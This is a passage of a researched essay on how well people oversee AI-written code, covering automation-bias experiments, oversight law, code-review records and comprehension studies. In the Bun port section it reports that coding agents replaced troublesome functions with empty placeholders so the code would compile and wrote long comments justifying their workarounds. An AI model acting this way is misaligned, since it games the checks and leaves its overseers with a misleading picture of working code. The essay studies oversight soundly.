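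Pilots can't switch off an aircraft in the air, but software teams can often go back to the previous version, so Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to stopping a program than to repairing it. A programmer who reviews an agent's code all day and writes none is in much the same position as the plant operator, and reviewers do approve some AI-written changes without comment.

### Testing the supervisors

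In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested the claim about watching in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

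Participants whose automated routine stayed equally reliable throughout detected about 33 percent of its failures, compared with about 82 percent for those whose routine kept changing in reliability. The researchers call this complacency, meaning a failure to check an automatic system often enough. Steady automation made people careless, apparently because it gave them no reason to look again. Good performance alone doesn't explain the result, since some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very well whichever routine they had, so in sessions this short, competition for attention did more harm than boredom.

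In Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer that told them when something needed their attention. All the students had gauges that were always correct. On the few occasions when the computer failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without it facing the same events. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

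Despite these figures, a very good adviser with a careless supervisor can do better than a careful person working alone, as long as the adviser's false recommendations don't do more harm than its correct ones prevent. Suppose the computer points out a share *r* of all problems, and people deal with all of those and 59 percent of the rest. Together they deal with *r* + 0.59(1 − *r*) of the problems, which exceeds the 97 percent that people manage alone once *r* is above about 0.93. But the problems that still get through will be the ones the computer doesn't detect, and people have become much worse at catching those.

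*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts, not just students, make these mistakes. It also found that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training, instructions and working in a team don't eliminate automation bias.

Experience seems to reduce the harm from wrong automated advice, but not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent.

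More recent experiments use language models. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a version of ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to judge an AI system's answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors who received unaltered advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a small study. Because both groups had AI advice, it measures the harm done by bad advice but doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

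Bainbridge's claim that skills fade has been tested more directly in hospitals. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop appeared within months. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the difference.

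None of these people were software engineers, and some of the differences favor engineers while others favor the students. A student in a simulator has seconds to respond, little training and nothing at stake. An engineer can often spend an hour reading logs, ask a colleague or run a test, and usually knows the system far better. Detection rates from simulators are therefore a poor guide to how often engineers would miss a fault. But the students faced several failures in a couple of hours, while an engineer may wait months for a serious one. The students' gauges were also always accurate. An engineer's graphs come from other software, which can fail together with the program it measures, as the monitoring tools did in the Apache breakdown.

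I would trust the direction of these results for engineers much more than their size.

### Rules that require a human

Governments have often responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that most people can't do what the policies ask of them, citing experiments like those on automation bias. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. When the algorithm goes wrong, that official gets the blame, and the people who chose and built it escape scrutiny.

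A city might want to use a program that often makes mistakes to decide who receives housing benefit. Many of the policies Green examined would allow this as long as an official could overrule the program. Green would require the city to justify using an algorithm for this decision at all, and to show evidence that its officials catch the program's mistakes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the program came into use.

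Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when organisations do it badly, and that people can oversee a system well if they have time, authority and information that doesn't come from the system itself. These conditions are close to those set out by Sterz and colleagues, and some evidence from real workplaces suggests that meeting them helps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

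The hotline staff had talked to the callers and could look up families' records, so they knew things that the score left out. This is probably the most important difference between them and the students with the simulator, who had correct gauges but little reason to keep reading them. It also suggests that a code reviewer needs independent information about a change. If an agent writes the change, its tests and its summary, a reviewer who reads only those has none. Tests written by somebody else, or measurements from the running system, would supply some.

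Green's position is largely compatible with that of his critics. The Allegheny study shows that good oversight is possible, and Green's proposal would require an organisation to show that its own oversight is good. They disagree mainly about what to do when an organisation has no such evidence. Supporters of a human check would often keep it anyway, because they think some oversight is better than none. Green thinks the check can do more harm than having none if it leads a government to use a system it would otherwise have rejected.

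Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal rule of this kind. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

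None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of them, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The classification depends on what a system is for, so a coding agent doesn't come under Article 14 merely because nobody can follow its code.

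Article 14 covers most of what the defenders of oversight ask for, and it mentions automation bias by name. It says overseers should be able to remain aware of the bias, but this is a weak remedy if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions don't prevent it. The article itself also doesn't require a maker to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch, and Green would want to see that evidence before anyone used the system.

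## What the records of software projects show

Software teams keep detailed records of how they supervise their work. Version control systems record who wrote each change, and review tools record who looked at it, their comments and whether they approved it. Researchers have to infer from these records how well people understood the changes.

### Before coding agents

In a field study by Xia and colleagues, which logged 3,148 hours of activity on seven projects, developers already spent more than half of their working time understanding code, when people still wrote nearly all of it by hand. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on this than junior ones, presumably because they already understood more of the code.

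Often very few people had such a model. A project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before the project was in serious trouble. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated it for 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They identified each file's main authors from who had created it and who had changed it since. They then removed the person with the most files, followed by the next, until more than half of the files had no main author left. If one person is the only main author of 40 of a project's 100 files, and another is the only main author of 15, losing both leaves 55 files without a main author, so the truck factor is two.

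The answer was one or two people for 65 percent of the projects. The estimate is rough, because a reviewer can understand a file without having edited it. When the researchers asked the projects' developers, about half of the usable replies agreed at least partly with the estimate. Having many contributors doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge of the code is widely shared. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49 percent of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2 percent of the commits.

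In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino and colleagues later examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315 that had lost all their key, or truck-factor, developers. New core developers took over 128 of these (41 percent) and kept them going. These survivals don't necessarily contradict Naur's view that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. His own example, the compiler that later programmers smothered in additions, would probably have counted as a survivor too, because people were still changing it.

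Developers also forget code while still working on a project. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Jacob Krüger and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with files they had worked on, and compared the answers with the version control records. Familiarity faded with time, roughly following the forgetting curve that psychologists use for other kinds of memory. Developers remembered a file better if they had edited it often or had written much of it themselves. The developers rated their own familiarity, and nobody tested whether the ratings were right. If writing and editing code help people remember it, a programmer who mostly approves other people's changes would know the code less well to begin with.

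So teams could easily lose knowledge of human-written software well before AI. Any study of coding agents has to compare them with such teams, not with one in which everybody understood everything.

### One company's attempt to double its output

The most detailed records of the change from human-written to AI-written code come from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business that sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis, which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling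 about 90 percent of new pull requests as AI-authored.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early users were already far more productive than their colleagues. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 25 after starting, a rise of 25 percent, while colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10 percent. The estimated effect of AI is then a rise of about 14 percent (1.25 ÷ 1.10). Developers started at different times, which makes it harder to mistake a single company-wide event for an effect of AI.

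The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI, at the level of use reached by then, increased pull requests by about 46 percent. They are more confident of the effect's direction than of its size, because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI and more productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, one of which wasn't statistically significant.

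The gain also varied with the age of the repository. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the data can't show whether the difference arose because working on old code requires knowledge that the code doesn't contain.

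Over the same period, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

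These percentages don't show the full change because the total number of pull requests also grew. The table converts them to counts, setting the early 2025 total at 100 pull requests and the later total at 310. The counts are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
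| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number merged without any human review rose about ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The records don't show whether an approval without a comment followed an hour of careful reading or a glance at the title.

Overall waiting times fell because more changes were completed without a written human comment, not because reviewers got faster. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Among pull requests that did receive a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

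These review figures are before-and-after counts for one company and are separate from the comparison between developers. There was no similar company that had held back from AI to compare them with. It is hard to think of another reason why review would shift to machines so quickly, but the counts alone can't prove the cause. He and colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case for AI because it has a generous budget and many new repositories, so a company with less money or older code might see a smaller surge.

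### What reverts miss

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If lighter review had let in a lot more bad code, that share should have risen. The number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level at April 2026 levels of AI use, but pull requests as a whole rose to 1.8 times.

The researchers also checked whether developers later had to repair AI-authored work. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

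He and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts are a narrow signal because somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is the best response. In the OkHttp example, a programmer who put ALPN back would have caused crashes on Android 4.4 only. If users of those old phones complained months later, the developers might well have written a new fix instead of reverting the change, and the count of reverts would have stayed the same. Counting reverts also misses outages with several causes, and code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

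The increase in bug fixes is harder to interpret. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers were making 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, a larger increase than for pull requests overall. They may have been clearing old defects that nobody had had time to fix, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which without the company's issue tracker. They also had to classify pull requests largely by title, and AI tools write titles more uniformly than people do.

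The larger gap for oversight is that reverts measure whether code works, not whether developers understand it. A team can have a low revert rate and a lot of cognitive debt, and nobody at this company tested what the developers knew.

### Reviews of agents' changes in public projects

Public projects offer a broader view, but their records are easier to misread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that coding agents wrote for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' marks of approval). Of these pull requests, 61 percent had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16 percent of the total.

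Maintainers do not appear to review agents' changes less often than human ones. When the researchers compared agents with people inside the same repositories, 71 percent of the agents' pull requests had received a review, compared with 65 percent of the human ones. People took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the human ones.

The 61 percent figure depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. Without the shared repositories, 23,980 agent pull requests remain, and about 74 percent of those had no recorded review. Many of these projects may review very few pull requests, whoever wrote them. Some may have a single developer who directs the agent and sees no reason to write a review.

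Among reviewed changes in the shared repositories, 25 percent of the human-written ones were reviewed by people alone, compared with only 8 percent of those by agents. Reviews with comments from both people and AI systems were more common for agents' changes. About 26 percent of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent for human-written changes. A person who tells an agent to fix a test is exercising some control, but may not have examined the code.

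Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody had left a comment, because they couldn't distinguish a silent approval from neglect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. Leaving out silent approvals understates how much human review took place, but the category also includes remarks as short as "thanks", which overstates it. The comparison also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

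Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. About 61 percent said they required more evidence for the AI-authored ones. 44 percent said they would block an AI-authored change if some doubt remained at the end of a review, compared with 19 percent for a human-authored one. With AI-authored changes, they were also more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves and less willing to rely on test coverage.

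Reviewers could be telling the truth about treating AI's changes more strictly, even though human review at the company had fallen so far. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to receive human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments and spent about 20 percent longer in review. The large number of changes could still have reduced the attention that any change received.

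A stricter attitude may not improve decisions either. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Telling them that an AI had written the revision had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Some projects now try to keep a person responsible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, summarises a survey in which Hora and Robbes examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found policies on AI contributions in 118 of them. Of these policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 percent required human involvement. If nobody checks what the person involved understood, such a requirement has the same weakness that Green found in government policies.

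### Anthropic's account of its own work

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it was merging by May of that year. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code and not their value. The company's figures also need some caution because it sells coding agents and uses them heavily.

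An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website. All of these bugs had escaped the company's checks at the time, so catching a third would be a useful improvement. The estimate doesn't include how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, which matters because engineers learn to ignore a tool that raises too many. The company also describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the estimate doesn't show how well the reviewer catches mistakes in code written by Claude, which was the more important question by 2026.

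In an example Anthropic gives from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this is partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The fixes were a real benefit, but they also left one engineer responsible for more than 800 changes to code that would have taken a person years to work through. An employee quoted in the essay describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though Anthropic doesn't report how many colleagues feel the same.

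Anthropic also has records of how its customers supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it continue without asking. In the company's paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users allowed this in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times.

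These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may not be worse supervision, since a person who clicks "yes" several hundred times a day is probably not reading every request, and an interruption at least shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment. But Bainbridge thought people were bad at watching and stepping in. In the longest 0.1 percent of turns, the time Claude Code worked before stopping also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in the three months to January 2026, although the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

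Anthropic points out that part of the rise in blanket approval may come from people adjusting the default to their taste as they learn the product. A count of interruptions also doesn't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't. To find out, someone would have to review a sample of sessions for harmful actions that nobody stopped, much as Parasuraman and colleagues counted the failures their participants had missed.

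### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from one programming language to another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project. Sumner started Bun in 2021 and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

Bun's original language, Zig, leaves programmers to decide when the program should release each piece of memory. Releasing memory too early or twice, or failing to release it, had regularly caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for the new language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner thought a small team of engineers would need a full year to translate the code, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features.

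Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the AI-assisted port took 11 days. After a study of code reviews at Cisco, Jason Cohen of the software company SmartBear recommended in 2006 that reviewers read no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, because they miss more defects when they go faster. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,339 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read the original code once. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) found that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective rate, and reading at 200 would take twice as long. To read the original code in 11 days, one person would have had to read more than 2,000 lines an hour, day and night. The port also added over a million new lines.

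At its peak, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines a minute, and a careful reviewer would have needed more than three hours to read each minute's output. This is Wiener's problem of speed in an ordinary software project. But Sumner had time that Wiener's driver heading for the wall did not, because he could keep the code from users until he was satisfied with it.

Tests replaced most of the reading that would otherwise have been needed to check the new code. Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against the Zig version and the Rust version. The suite makes about a million checks of Bun's behavior. When the new code first ran on the project's automatic testing system, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 were still failing, and after a few more days every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and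 processor that Bun supports.

The compiler was another check. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 copies of Claude. At least two other copies also reviewed every change. Each reviewer saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

The reviewers found mistakes that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. By then the program would already have released memory that the library needed, and the library would have released it again. The move to Rust was meant to prevent this kind of bug, but Rust's compiler did not detect it because the library was outside its control.

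Sumner didn't read everything, and he generally corrected the process that produced the code rather than the code itself, which he left to the agents. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read through the resulting guides and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output for problems. At one point, the agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders to make the code compile, and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He changed the reviewers' instructions so that they rejected any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

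He also tried to keep his team's existing knowledge of the code useful. He asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, with the same architecture, and put off making it more natural Rust until after the release. An engineer who knew where the old program handled network connections should therefore find the new code in the corresponding place. This probably did more for human understanding than any other decision in the project, because people could keep much of their mental model even though every line changed.

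The new version went into wide use quickly. In July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched the Claude Code binary on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun.

The same result can't be expected from every large program, because not all have tests like Bun's. Those tests gave Sumner a check that was independent of the agents doing the port. Bun's developers had spent years writing them to record what the program ought to do, though they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. A bank with a payroll system from the 1980s, few tests and no surviving authors could have an agent translate it just as fast, but it would have much less to compare the result with. Its staff would have to check the code by reading it, at 400 lines an hour.

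## How well programmers understand code that AI wrote for them

To find out how well programmers understand their code, researchers have to question them about it or ask them to repair something in it, because project records can't show this. Several groups have now done so, mostly with small programs and a few dozen participants.

### Finding errors in code they had just produced

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig, reports one of the most direct tests of how well programmers understand code that AI wrote for them. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand, produced another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third task without programming it. This crossover design compares participants with themselves, so it matters less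 if a few are unusually good programmers. The tasks were to remove the line break at the end of a text, turn a percentage into a grade, and calculate an invoice. The researchers varied which task each person did by hand, in case one was easier than the others.

The participants believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to memorise anything. Once their programs had passed a set of tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. The participants then looked for the errors using only the code, the task description and an example. They also looked for five errors in an unfamiliar program for the third task.

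| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Time looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last row allow for differences in skill, task and order. (One sentence in the paper says that people took longer per error in their own code than in unseen code, but its tables show the opposite.)

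People understood AI-assisted code somewhat less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code they had never seen. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program evidently help people understand the resulting code. People needed an estimated 22 percent less time per error in the hand-written code than in the AI-assisted code, but this figure is quite uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 38 percent.

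Writing and checking together took 26 minutes 44 seconds by hand and 17 minutes 4 seconds with AI. Using AI saved about ten minutes of writing but added 30 seconds of checking, so at that rate people would have to return to the code about 20 times before they lost the time they had saved. This estimate leaves out the errors they missed. The 35 participants found 124 of the 140 errors in hand-written code and 112 of the 140 in AI-assisted code, which is roughly one extra missed error for every three people. A single wrong invoice could easily take up more than ten minutes of a company's time.

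The participants don't seem to have used the time they saved to check the code more carefully. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one summed up the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings also showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two kinds of program.

Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had remembered the original code in 59 percent of the cases where they found an error in their own work, compared with 34 percent for AI-assisted code. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can spot that it has been changed to a minus without understanding the calculation. But programmers also use memory when maintaining real software, and it is part of what a team loses when somebody leaves.

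Each program was a single method (a small, named piece of code), and participants returned to it in the same session, so the experiment didn't test how well programmers understand 50,000 lines of code after six months. The chatbot also ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the researchers' trials, it failed the grading task on the first attempt every time, so participants probably had to examine and correct its code. A better model might leave them with less to correct and therefore less understanding. Oertel and colleagues also suggest that a better model could instead improve understanding by writing code closer to what the programmer expected.

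### Asking for explanations or handing over the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers still learn an unfamiliar tool when an AI helps them use it. The tool was Trio, a Python library for writing programs that can do other work while they wait for something, such as a server's reply.

According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python every week but didn't know Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two features, and half of the participants worked with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used, and they knew about the quiz in advance.

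The AI group scored about 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for people who had coded by hand. The "17% lower" in the summary refers to percentage points; in relative terms, the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults, the skill people most need when they check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes earlier, but that difference could be due to chance.

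Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it for most of the writing or debugging and averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. Another twelve, who asked for explanations along with the code or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the people without AI. The best scores, averaging 86 percent, came from people who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, though only two people did this. The four who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored lowest, at 24 percent.

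Shen and Tamkin didn't assign participants to these ways of working, so the differences may partly reflect who chose them. Someone who finds Trio confusing from the start is probably more likely to hand the work to the AI. Oertel and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the same weakness. Their participants took longer to find errors if they had kept more of the chatbot's lines or had pasted in the task description instead of writing their own prompts.

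People may learn partly by making mistakes. The participants who coded by hand in the Trio experiment ran into more errors, including errors involving the concepts on the quiz, and had to resolve them alone. Five of Oertel's participants thought that the mistakes they made while writing had shown them where to look for the planted ones.

Retyping AI-written code doesn't seem to improve understanding on its own. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that about half of Shen and Tamkin's AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. They scored as poorly on the quiz as those who pasted it. Some of the practitioners whose articles Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed recommend retyping an agent's suggestions to build a mental model through "muscle memory". If the quiz scores are a guide, asking the agent questions would work better.

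Goedecke, a software engineer, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. He points out that the AI users were about 25 percent faster when participants who retyped the AI's code are excluded, and that the experiment used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. He also argues that engineers are paid to deliver working software, not to learn. He suggests they may need to set aside perhaps a fifth of their time to study their codebases, much as doctors take courses to keep up with medicine.

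Goedecke also argues that faster work could mean more learning overall. If people learn three-quarters as much from each task with AI, they learn more in total if they complete over a third more tasks. He isn't sure that this happens in practice. Even if it does, cognitive debt depends on how much the work requires people to understand, as well as on how much they do. Suppose one programmer adds a feature by hand and understands all of it, while another uses AI to add two and understands three-quarters of each. The second programmer has learned more, but the software contains half a feature's worth of code that nobody understands.

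### Why the experiments disagree

Results from other experiments are less consistent. In one by Qiao and colleagues, as summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 15 people worked on an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but not their understanding of the code, although those who frequently checked its work understood more. In an experiment with 21 people, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent scored substantially lower when asked what was in their code and what it was for.

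These researchers measured different kinds of understanding. Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library, Qiao and colleagues tested knowledge of an existing codebase, and Oertel and colleagues tested people on a few lines of their own code. Someone who works on existing code has to read most of it whether or not an AI helps with the changes, but when an AI writes a program from scratch, the programmer loses the main opportunity to learn it.

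The tools also differ in how much they leave to the user. A person using a chatbot usually has to decide what to ask, choose what to copy and find where it belongs, while a coding agent can do all of this by itself. The result from Balepur and colleagues suggests that these tasks build understanding. If so, experiments with chatbots underestimate how much understanding people lose when they use agents. This matters because much professional work has now moved to agents.

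Small experiments can also miss a real difference. If researchers split 21 people into two groups, they would detect a gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's only about a third of the time. A finding of "no major difference" among so few people is therefore weak evidence that AI does no harm.

Even where average understanding stays the same, some programmers may understand much less. Tavantzis and colleagues describe Alakmeh's experiment differently from Oertel and colleagues because they concentrate on the participants who let the AI direct the work. These participants could complete the tasks but were significantly less able to explain their work or apply what they had learned elsewhere. Both summaries can be accurate. If ten of a company's engineers question the AI and two hand all their work to it, average understanding might change little, but the company could still have trouble when one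 of those two is on call.

### Making people explain the code first

If asking questions protects understanding, a tool could require people to show that they understand the code before they use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested such an "explanation gate" with 78 current students and recent graduates of intensive coding courses who knew basic JavaScript. They had 90 minutes to build a web app that lets students choose courses and see whether the times clash.

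The participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 26. One group wrote the app by hand, using the official documentation. Another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in their editor. The third group had the same AI, but whenever they tried to insert a block of its code, the editor required them to explain how it worked first. Another model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation from 1 to 5, with 3 as the passing score. Anyone who scored lower received a few guiding questions and had to try again.

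To pass, people had to explain cause and effect, for example that the app waits for the database to confirm a course before adding it to the list, so that the list matches the database. They would fail if they wrote only that clicking a button adds a course to the list. People needed 2.4 attempts on average, and in most rejected attempts they just repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

After this stage, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI for everyone and planted a fault in each person's app. The app no longer waited for the server to confirm that a course had been added, and no longer undid the change if the request failed. A student could add a course, see it on the screen, and find it gone after refreshing the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

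| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score of the app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time spent building it | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate slowed people by about 16 minutes, but they still finished well before the hand-coders, and their apps were almost as good as those of the unrestricted group. Far more of them could then repair the app. The six people in the unrestricted group who succeeded had asked the AI for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those in the group who failed, which fits the pattern in the Trio experiment.

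The gate's benefit may be smaller outside this experiment, because its standard question also asked how the code "handles state updates" (keeps track of what has changed), and the planted fault was in that part of the code. The gated group had therefore practised explaining the code they later had to repair, and many of those who succeeded said they knew where to look only because of the gate. Researchers could test whether the gate builds general understanding by planting a fault that its question doesn't point to. The gated group also spent longer with their code, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have helped.

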